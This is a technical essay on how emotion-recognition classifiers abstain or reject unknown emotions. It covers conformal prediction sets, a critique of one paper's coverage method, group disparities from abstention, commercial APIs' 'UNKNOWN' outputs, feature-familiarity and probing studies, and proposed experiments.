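Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one and chooses the threshold so that the set usually contains the right label. The developer sets a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$ and needs $n$ labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, called the calibration set. The basic version has four steps:

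1. For each calibration example, subtract the probability of its true label from 1. This score is high when the classifier gave the true label a low probability.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new input, return every label with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$.

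Suppose nine calibration faces have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so $\hat{q}$ is 0.60 and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.40. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the position is 9, $\hat{q}$ is 0.80 and the cut-off is 0.20. Four new faces would get these sets:

| Face | Highest probabilities | Set at $\alpha = 0.2$ | Set at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
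|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly happy | Happiness 0.85 | Happiness | Happiness |
| Ambiguous | Sadness 0.46, neutral 0.44 | Sadness, neutral | Sadness, neutral |
| Hard to read | Fear 0.35, surprise 0.30, anger 0.21 | Empty | Fear, surprise, anger |
| Contemptuous | Happiness 0.59, neutral 0.22 | Happiness | Happiness, neutral |

The guarantee requires the new face and the calibration faces to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new face's score is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it is among the lowest eight with a probability of 80%. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated. A bad classifier just gets larger sets. (Papers on conformal prediction call the probability that the set contains the true label "coverage", which is different from the share of inputs that get an answer.)

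The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If 80% of faces are neutral, the sets could contain the right label for 97% of neutral faces and only 62% of the others, and the overall rate would still be 90%.

The guarantee fails when faces show contempt, because no prediction set can contain that label. If 20% of faces show unknown emotions and the sets contain the right label for 90% of the rest, they contain the right label for only 72% of all faces. Adding contemptuous faces to the calibration set wouldn't help, because the classifier outputs no probability for contempt, so there is no way to calculate a score for them.

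### What large and empty sets mean

Developers can't reliably treat a set with several labels as a sign of ambiguity or an empty set as a sign of a new emotion. In the table, the same hard-to-read face gets an empty set at one $\alpha$ and three labels at the other, and the contemptuous face never gets an empty set.

An empty set always misses the true label, so under the guarantee at most a share $\alpha$ of known inputs can get one. Rejecting every input with an empty set therefore limits mistaken rejections, but it doesn't ensure that the system detects unknown emotions. With the score used above, a set is empty exactly when the top softmax probability is below $1 - \hat{q}$. This is an ordinary softmax threshold, which barely detects contempt. A better rejection score, calibrated the same way, would detect more unknown inputs at the same rate of mistaken rejections.

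*Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (Yu, Long and Tang, 2025) applied conformal prediction to speech, with road rage as the motivating example. Its five small networks, trained on six emotions from IEMOCAP, reached almost 100% accuracy on their training clips but only 32% to 43% on IEMOCAP's test clips. On clips of four emotions from TESS, a corpus recorded by two actresses, accuracy was 20% to 23%, below the 25% that answering "anger" every time would score if the four emotions are equally common.

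The sets still met their targets on both corpora when the calibration clips came from the same corpus as the test clips, but they were often too large to be useful. With a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the average IEMOCAP set had four or more of the six labels for most of the networks, and some networks returned all four labels for every TESS clip. A set that contains angry, happy, sad and neutral doesn't show whether a driver is angry, so it doesn't help to prevent road rage.

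These sets are large because the IEMOCAP-trained networks are bad at recognizing TESS clips, not because the speech is ambiguous. A network that Yu and colleagues trained on TESS classified 99.82% of its test clips correctly.

Empty sets were also common for known emotions. At a tolerated miss rate ($\alpha$) of 90%, the average IEMOCAP set had about 0.2 labels, so at least about four in five sets must have been empty. Nobody would choose that rate in practice, but some averages were already below one label at 60%. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the sets by allowing more errors, without changing the networks' probabilities. Yu and colleagues interpret the smaller sets as greater certainty, but set size is a sensible measure of uncertainty only at a fixed $\alpha$.

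They also tested a version that controls the average of a chosen loss instead of the miss rate. Their loss is 1 when the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, so this version gives the same threshold as the basic one. A different loss could be more useful, such as one that penalizes missing anger more than missing neutral.

### Calibrating on one corpus and testing on another

When Yu and colleagues calibrated on IEMOCAP and tested on TESS, the basic method's sets contained the right label less often than promised. This is what one would expect, since clips from two corpora are not exchangeable. They propose a method that compares each candidate label's score $s$ with the scores of five calibration clips:

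$$E_t = \frac{6\,s}{s_1 + \dots + s_5 + s}, \qquad M_t = \max\{(1-\gamma)E_t + \gamma M_{t-1},\; 1\}$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and $M_0 = 1$. The set includes a label if $M_t$ is below $1/\alpha$. Yu and colleagues report that this method meets its target on TESS even though the basic method doesn't.

The method can meet strict targets only by including every label. $E_t$ can't exceed 6, so neither can $M_t$. With a tolerated miss rate of 10%, excluding a label would require an $M_t$ of at least 10. Every set therefore contains every label whenever $\alpha$ is below 1/6. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't control set size, but that understates the problem.

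For larger values of $\alpha$, the argument for the guarantee has gaps. It assumes that the six clips in a batch are exchangeable, but five come from IEMOCAP and one from TESS. The proof also requires that $M_t$ not increase on average, but it leaves out the step of taking the maximum with 1, which can raise the average. For example, if $M_{t-1}$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $E_t$ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, then $M_t$ is 1 or 1.5, which averages 1.25. The method also updates $M_t$ with the true label of each test clip, which a system in a car would not have.

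A journal version, *Coverage-guaranteed speech emotion recognition via calibrated uncertainty-adaptive prediction sets* (2025), adds a third dataset and tests across languages. A developer moving to a new corpus is safer recalibrating on labelled clips from that corpus.

### Who gets no answer

Abstention can improve a system's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some people. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, call this an insidious failure, because the system looks better unless someone checks each group separately. An invented example with two groups of 100 speakers shows how it can happen:

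| | Accuracy if the system answers everyone | Speakers who get an answer | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 80 | 98% |
| Group B | 60% | 50 | 56% |
| Both | 75% | 130 | 82% |

The threshold works well for group A, where most wrong answers have low confidence. In group B, the classifier is often confident for a bad reason. For example, it may have learned to treat a loud voice as angry, and many speakers in group B may talk loudly when happy. A higher threshold then removes correct answers along with wrong ones, and the gap between the groups grows from 30 to about 42 percentage points.

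*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey that covers this work, explains that the accuracy gap between groups before any abstention strongly indicates how large the gap will become. Jones and colleagues found that abstention can still work well if the groups start with equal accuracy. The classifier should therefore be improved before adding abstention, for example with training that prioritizes the group with the highest error.

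Cogito's *Interspeech 2019* (2019), a company blog post about its own research, describes a speech model that recognized emotional activation better in men than in women. The model was trained on more than 33,000 utterances from radio shows. Abstention could widen an existing gap like this, but the result covers only accuracy. A direct test would compare coverage and error rates for men and women at several thresholds.

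Besides being less accurate for some groups, a system may also answer them less often. Sridhar and Busso's system was least certain about moderate emotions, so it would probably abstain more often on people who speak with little expression. If a clinic gives extra attention to patients whom the system labels distressed, those people could miss that attention even if the system never mislabels them. Jones and colleagues leave the downsides of abstaining and differences in coverage between groups to future work.

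Someone could also create these differences deliberately. Rabanser shows that a model's operator can make it artificially uncertain about chosen inputs while keeping its accuracy high, and then refuse service to the people those inputs came from under the appearance of caution. He proposes auditing the model's calibration on reference data to find groups for which the model is right much more often than its confidence implies. Cryptographic proof would confirm that the audited model is the one in use.

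### What commercial systems return

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Rekognition, an image analysis service. AWS's reference page *Emotion* lists nine possible values: happy, sad, angry, confused, disgusted, surprised, calm, fear and "UNKNOWN". Neither that page nor *FaceDetail*, which describes the full result for a face, explains what triggers "UNKNOWN". The value could mean that no listed emotion fits, that the classifier can't decide, or that the training data had an "unknown" category. A customer could learn more by sending Rekognition photographs of contemptuous, ambiguous and blurred faces and comparing how often each type gets "UNKNOWN".

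Rekognition also returns separate values for face-detection confidence, whether the face is covered, and image quality. A developer can use these to filter out unusable pictures without relying on "UNKNOWN".

Google's Vision service instead rates joy, anger, sorrow and surprise separately, as shown in the sample code in Google Cloud's face detection guide, *偵測圖片中的臉孔和臉部特徵*. A contemptuous face could therefore be rated "very unlikely" for all four, which a softmax classifier can't express. But a neutral face could get the same ratings, so they wouldn't identify a new emotion. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision V1p3beta1 API*, "UNKNOWN" on this scale means the likelihood is unknown.

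FaceReader, made by the company Noldus, gives each expression an intensity from 0 to 1 and has several codes for failures. Noldus' *FaceReader 10 advanced options* and Noldus' *FaceReader 10 export analysis results* define "unknown" in two different ways:

| Output | Documented meaning |
|---|---|
| FIND-FAILED | The program can't find a face |
| FIT-FAILED | It finds a face but can't model it |
| UNKNOWN, in the export settings | It models the face but can't determine the expression |
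| Unknown, in the log of emotional states | It can't find a face or can't model it |

One FaceReader log in *A Multimodal Dataset for Investigating Working Memory in Presence of Music* covers 1.96 seconds of video, of which about 68% is labeled "Unknown" and the rest "Neutral". From that log alone, a researcher can't tell whether the person looked away or had an expression that the program couldn't classify. Noldus' detailed log would be more useful here because it keeps the failure codes separate.

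### After an abstention

A system's next step after abstaining should depend on why it abstained. It can ask for another recording if the first is unusable, report both labels if a voice could be sad or neutral, and refer the recording to a person if the emotion seems unlike those it was trained on.

AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describes a way to send predictions to human reviewers, either when confidence falls below a threshold or as a random sample. Using both would be sensible because the random sample can catch high-confidence errors that the threshold misses, such as contemptuous faces labeled happy.

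Human review is expensive and doesn't always settle which label is right. At 75% coverage, a system that receives 10,000 clips a day would send 2,500 of them to reviewers. In Sridhar and Busso's five-emotion test, the annotators' kappa on the rejected clips was only 0.259, so a second reviewer would often choose a different label. Reviewers therefore need the same "not on the list" and "can't tell" options as annotators, and important cases need more than one reviewer. In a clinic, it may be better to ask the patient.

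Some uses leave no time for review. When a car's system can't classify the driver's voice, it has to act within seconds, and the safest response is usually to infer nothing about emotion and rely on other evidence, such as steering. The system should record the result as missing, not as "neutral" or "calm". Anyone who averages the remaining results should also report how many are missing, because a system that abstains mostly on moderate emotions will make drivers seem more emotional than they are.

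## What rejection shows about a model's understanding of emotion

A clinic can use a system that rejects contemptuous faces without knowing why it works, but whether the system has learned anything about emotion depends on what it responds to. That might be a raised corner of the mouth, the absence of a smile or a frown, or just a difference between the cameras that took the pictures.

### What a good result would establish

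Suppose a system accepts happy, sad and angry faces of people it has never trained on, and rejects contemptuous faces of the same people in the same light. An AUROC above 0.5 for separating the two groups must then come from something that changes with the expression. Both results are needed, because a system that rejected whatever was unfamiliar would also reject the new people's happy faces.

This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish that the model understands emotion. People often show contempt by raising one corner of the mouth, so a model that only detects lopsided mouths could pass the test. It would also reject a happy person's lopsided smile. The evidence would be stronger if the model rejected several unknown emotions that share no single movement.

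Schrüfer and colleagues' speech test partly meets this standard, because its known and unseen emotions came from the same corpus. But bored speech could have stood out just because it was slow and quiet.

### Missing familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that the maximum logit works for rejecting unknown inputs mainly because those inputs lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them.

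Many of the features that make up a logit have a high value when a particular pattern is present. An object from a new class activates fewer of the features that count towards any known class, so its largest logit is lower. In a network trained on six classes of small photographs, pictures from those classes had about ten features above a fixed level, compared with about six features for pictures from four new classes.

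Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and dogs, and tested it on seven others, including cats and buses. To find out which features respond to the object, they blurred it and left the background sharp. For the new picture with the lowest top logit, they compared each feature's contribution with its average for the known class that logit represents. Features that respond to the object and count in the class's favour lowered the logit by 6.23, while the other object-related features lowered it by 1.29 in total. Across all 857 new pictures, the first group accounted for nearly all of the variation in the top logit.

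In the new pictures that looked most familiar, those features raised the logit instead of lowering it. A contemptuous face could have this effect if its raised mouth corner activated the detectors for happiness. Dietterich and Guyer also expect the method to miss a new object that appears beside a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all the usual features. A polite smile on an embarrassed face might hide the embarrassment in the same way.

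They derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested them:

| Prediction | Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit beats Mahalanobis distance, which uses all features | Mahalanobis, then maximum logit | 0.597, 0.883 |
| Hiding a known object makes it look new | Known objects visible, then blurred | 0.671, 0.540 |
| Training on additional classes improves rejection | 10 classes, then 90 | 0.757, 0.886 |

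All three results matched the predictions, but they are weaker evidence than the feature analysis. The first doesn't hold everywhere, since Mahalanobis-type scores were at or near the top in the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* tests. A true novelty detector might also reject a heavily blurred dog, because it is an unusual sight. Almost any theory would predict the third result, that more classes lead to better features.

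Results on faces test the hypothesis indirectly. A neutral face lacks the raised brows, open mouths and frowns of other expressions, so under the hypothesis it should be relatively easy to reject when neutral is the held-out class. In Zhang and colleagues' results for each expression, neutral was the easiest to detect for softmax and DIAS on both RAF-DB and FERPlus, and the easiest or second easiest for PROSER. With DIAS on RAF-DB, the AUROC for neutral was 0.778, compared with an average of 0.714.

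However, neutral was the hardest expression for EOW on FERPlus, at 0.529. Softmax also discards the overall strength of the logits, and its AUROC for neutral was only 0.566 on RAF-DB, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

If the hypothesis is right, an unfamiliar expression that activates few detectors will resemble a neutral face, and a system that has neutral as a known class, as most do, may accept it as neutral. Dietterich and Guyer suggest looking for regions with interesting content that don't activate the expected features. For faces, a developer could measure how far the muscles have moved from rest. A face with a lot of movement but few familiar features would be a better candidate for a new expression than a face at rest.

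### What the features contain and what the score uses

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why the useful features may not exist. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Similarly, if a classifier can separate its seven expressions without detecting whether a smile is lopsided, training may never produce a feature for lopsidedness.

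A system can fail to reject unknown classes because its features lack the necessary information, or because its rejection score doesn't make good use of the information they contain. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) separates these causes by training a second classifier, called an "oracle", on the network's features with labelled examples of both known and unknown classes. A deployed system wouldn't have labels for the unknown classes, so the oracle is useful only for diagnosis. If it succeeds where the ordinary score fails, the problem is the score rather than the features.

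Garrepalli used two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with six known and four unknown classes, and CIFAR-100 with 80 known and 20 unknown. He also trained networks on all the classes to see how good the features could get:

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle on the same features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle on features trained with the unknown classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

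On both datasets, more of the shortfall came from the score than from the features. The clearest case is a CIFAR-10 network that Garrepalli also trained to reconstruct its input images. Its oracle reached 0.983, while its maximum logit reached only 0.787. The features contained nearly all the information needed to detect the unknown classes, but the score hardly benefited from it.

A better formula would not necessarily solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues found that restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in the features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unknown classes to find those directions, and the directions that helped detect one set of unknown pictures made the method worse at detecting others. In emotion recognition, a score adjusted to detect contempt might therefore become worse at detecting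 boredom.

They conclude that standard classifiers are fundamentally unsuited to detecting new classes because their scores measure other things, such as whether the features are unusual or the label is in doubt. This description is fair, but the scores can still be useful when what they measure coincides with novelty. A developer has to check whether it does for each kind of unknown input.

A clinic's system could therefore accept contemptuous faces for several reasons, which call for different repairs:

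| Oracle's AUROC | Score's AUROC | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The features don't separate contempt from the known emotions |
| High | Low | The score doesn't use the information in the features |
| High | High | The threshold is too permissive |

Only the first row suggests that the network is missing information about contempt. Wu and colleagues' evidential classifier did better than softmax on disputed speech when both used the same frozen speech network, which shows that the output stage can matter.

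### Expression information in networks trained for other tasks

Garrepalli's oracle is similar to a linear probe but more powerful. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduces the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on one layer of a network without changing the network. If the probe can identify expressions in new pictures, that layer contains information about expressions in an easily readable form.

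Networks that were never trained on expressions also contain this information. *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations* (2020) examined a network trained to verify people's identity. A two-dimensional plot of its features showed no grouping by emotion, but an emotion classifier trained on the frozen features detected emotional information. The researchers then retrained the classifier with random shares of the features switched off, and concluded that almost all of the features carried some of that information.

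Schwartz, O’Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, tested the relationship between identity and expression recognition in both directions. They trained one network to identify 1,503 people and another to label seven expressions. They then froze both networks and trained new output layers to read identity and expression from each. The test pictures came from the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces (KDEF), in which 70 people pose the same seven expressions. To make the task harder, the researchers tested each output layer on a camera angle it had not trained on.

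Both networks contained information about identity and expression, and whichever one a network had not been trained on became easier to read in later layers. Training on expression therefore doesn't remove identity from the features, so a distance score that uses all of them could reject a happy face just because the person is new. Schwartz and colleagues also found that the directions that distinguish people became closer to perpendicular to those that distinguish expressions in later layers. A score could in principle use only the expression directions, if the developer knew which ones they were.

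Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, found that a network trained on identity had units tuned to particular basic expressions, and that these units confused expressions in ways that resemble human mistakes. But one of the researchers reports on a web page, *Human-like facial experession in DCNN*, that expression-selective units also appeared in a network trained on objects and in one with random weights, though only the identity network's units responded in a human-like way. The mere existence of a "fear unit" is therefore very weak evidence that a network has learned about fear.

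Probes have a similar problem. As *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a probe's accuracy depends on its own power as well as on the features. Some researchers therefore prefer the simplest possible probe, so that it can't learn the task itself. Others prefer the most powerful one, because a weak probe can miss information in the features. Running the same probe on a network with random weights gives a baseline for either choice. Schwartz and colleagues included this baseline, along with a network trained on aerial views of land.

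A successful probe shows only that the information can be extracted from a network's features. The identity network contained information about expressions, but its original output was a person's name. Similarly, a probe could show that an emotion classifier's features contain information about contempt, but a separate experiment would be needed to show that the rejection score uses that information.

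### Whether "unknown emotion" has a fixed meaning

All of these tests assume that contempt is either on the list or off it. Psychologists disagree about whether emotions divide up so neatly.

Basic emotion theory, closely associated with Paul Ekman, holds that a few distinct emotions have characteristic facial expressions that people recognize across cultures. Its best-known evidence comes from Ekman and Wallace Friesen's work with the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with Western media. The Fore usually matched photographs of faces to emotional stories as the theory predicts, although they had trouble telling fear from surprise. The main objection is that choosing from a few options can produce agreement, as Russell's forced-choice experiments showed.

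Sharp boundaries in how people perceive expressions don't prove that the emotions themselves have sharp boundaries. People confidently sort photographs that gradually blend two expressions into separate groups, with a steep boundary between them, according to *Categorical Perception of Fear and Anger Expressions*. They do the same with colours, although wavelengths form a continuum. The paper also notes that researchers still debate how many basic emotions there are.

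In 2017, Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner asked people what they felt while watching more than 2,000 short videos and found 27 categories of emotion, joined by gradients such as the one from anxiety to fear to horror. The number may depend on the videos and the response options. Because the study measured reported feelings, it doesn't show that people have 27 distinguishable facial expressions.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in a 2019 review that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary greatly between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same movements can accompany different emotions. A scowl may mean anger, concentration or a stomach ache. Defenders of a closer link between faces and feelings can reply that people rarely judge an isolated face, and that voice, posture and context add information. Cowen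 and colleagues later reported that 16 kinds of facial expression occur in similar contexts around the world, a finding that Zhang and colleagues cite as a reason to look beyond the basic emotions. Similar contexts don't guarantee similar feelings, though, because people also smile at weddings when they are unhappy to be there.

These views imply different correct answers for the same face. If contempt is a basic emotion with its own expression, a seven-label system should reject a contemptuous face. If emotions shade into each other, a face between contempt and disgust is only partly unknown, and a degree of fit would describe it better than a yes-or-no rejection. If facial movements are weak evidence of feelings without context, the system can reject an unfamiliar expression, but the rejection doesn't show that the person feels an unfamiliar emotion.

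"Unknown emotion" is therefore well defined only relative to a list of labels and a procedure for applying them. Researchers can use that definition to compute an AUROC on AffectNet, but not to establish what kinds of emotion exist.

### Expressions, labels and feelings

A system could recognize an expression, predict how observers will label it, or infer what the person feels, and testing each ability requires different evidence. To test whether a system recognizes a one-sided raised mouth corner, researchers need a record of the facial movements. To test whether it predicts the label "contempt", they need labels from several observers. To test whether it infers feelings, they need evidence from outside the face, such as the person's own report, which may be incomplete or dishonest.

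The rejection tests on photographs use observers' labels, so at most they test whether a model can predict those labels. In CREMA-D, a dataset of acted speech, listeners usually reached a majority label but identified the intended emotion less than half the time. A model that reproduced the majority label perfectly would often be wrong about the emotion the actor meant to express, and the actor may not have felt that emotion.

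A rejection is informative about feelings only if the label is also informative about them. If observers label scowls of concentration as "contempt", a system can learn to reject those scowls along with real contempt, and its AUROC will go up.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The KDEF pictures would suit a test with matched actors, because every person poses every expression. Researchers could hold out fear, train on the other six expressions from 35 of the 70 people, and test on all seven expressions from the remaining 35. With two frontal pictures of each person per expression, the test set would contain 70 fearful faces and 420 faces with known expressions. The ratio is the same for every person, so a score that depended only on the person's identity would have an AUROC of 0.5.

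New pictures of the training actors would make the test more informative. The table shows what each kind of score should do:

| Test picture | Score responds to the expression | Score responds to the person | Score responds to missing familiar features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, training actor | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Happiness, new actor | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Fear, training actor | Reject | Accept | Usually reject |
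| Happiness, training actor, mouth covered | Accept, or ask for a clearer picture | Accept | Reject |

The test needs the covered mouth because the second and third rows can't separate sensitivity to expressions from sensitivity to missing features. To avoid the problem with Dietterich and Guyer's blurring, the researchers should include some covered mouths in training, so that the covering isn't itself new. They should also repeat the test with each expression held out in turn.

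Recording conditions need the same treatment. For speech, the known and unknown clips should have the same speakers, sentences, microphone and volume. The researchers would then record more clips of the known emotions with a different microphone and calculate a second AUROC for how well the score separates these from the original recordings. An AUROC of 0.80 for emotion and 0.52 for the microphone would suggest that the score responds mainly to emotion. If both were 0.80, the system would be rejecting recordings from a new microphone about as readily as new emotions.

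Unknown emotions should also vary in how closely they resemble known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) varies this resemblance for other categories by counting the steps, from one to seven, between known and new classes in a taxonomy. The new classes that a network confidently mistakes for known ones tend to be very similar to them, which the paper calls the "familiarity trap". Emotions have no agreed taxonomy, but researchers can create graded differences by morphing one expression into another.

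*Behavioral characterization of dynamic facial expression perception in rhesus monkeys* used such morphs with animals. The monkeys' judgments of natural videos had also depended on who made the expression and where that individual was looking, so the researchers switched to an animated face with one identity and a constant gaze, and changed its expression in steps of 25%. The monkeys' choices followed these steps. Because the morphs ran between expressions the monkeys had learned, the experiment tested known categories.

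A rejection test would need two series of morphs of the same person, one from happiness to an unknown emotion such as fear, and one from happiness to sadness, which is known. A score that detects new expressions should rise along the first series and stay low along the second. If it only measures doubt or missing features, it should also rise in the middle of the second series and fall again towards sadness. Morphing can leave visible traces, so researchers should also blend two happy pictures of the same person and check that the system accepts the result.

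Finally, people could label the same faces from the same list, with "none of these" as an extra option. The AffectNet annotators almost never agreed on "none", so this test needs many people per face and should compare the model's score with the share of them who choose "none". Suppose 18 of 20 people choose "none" for one contemptuous face and only four do for another, while the rest call it neutral. A model that rejects the first face and accepts the second as neutral behaves much as people do. A model that does the opposite could have the same AUROC, because both faces are labeled "contempt", but it would probably be responding to something other than what people see in them.
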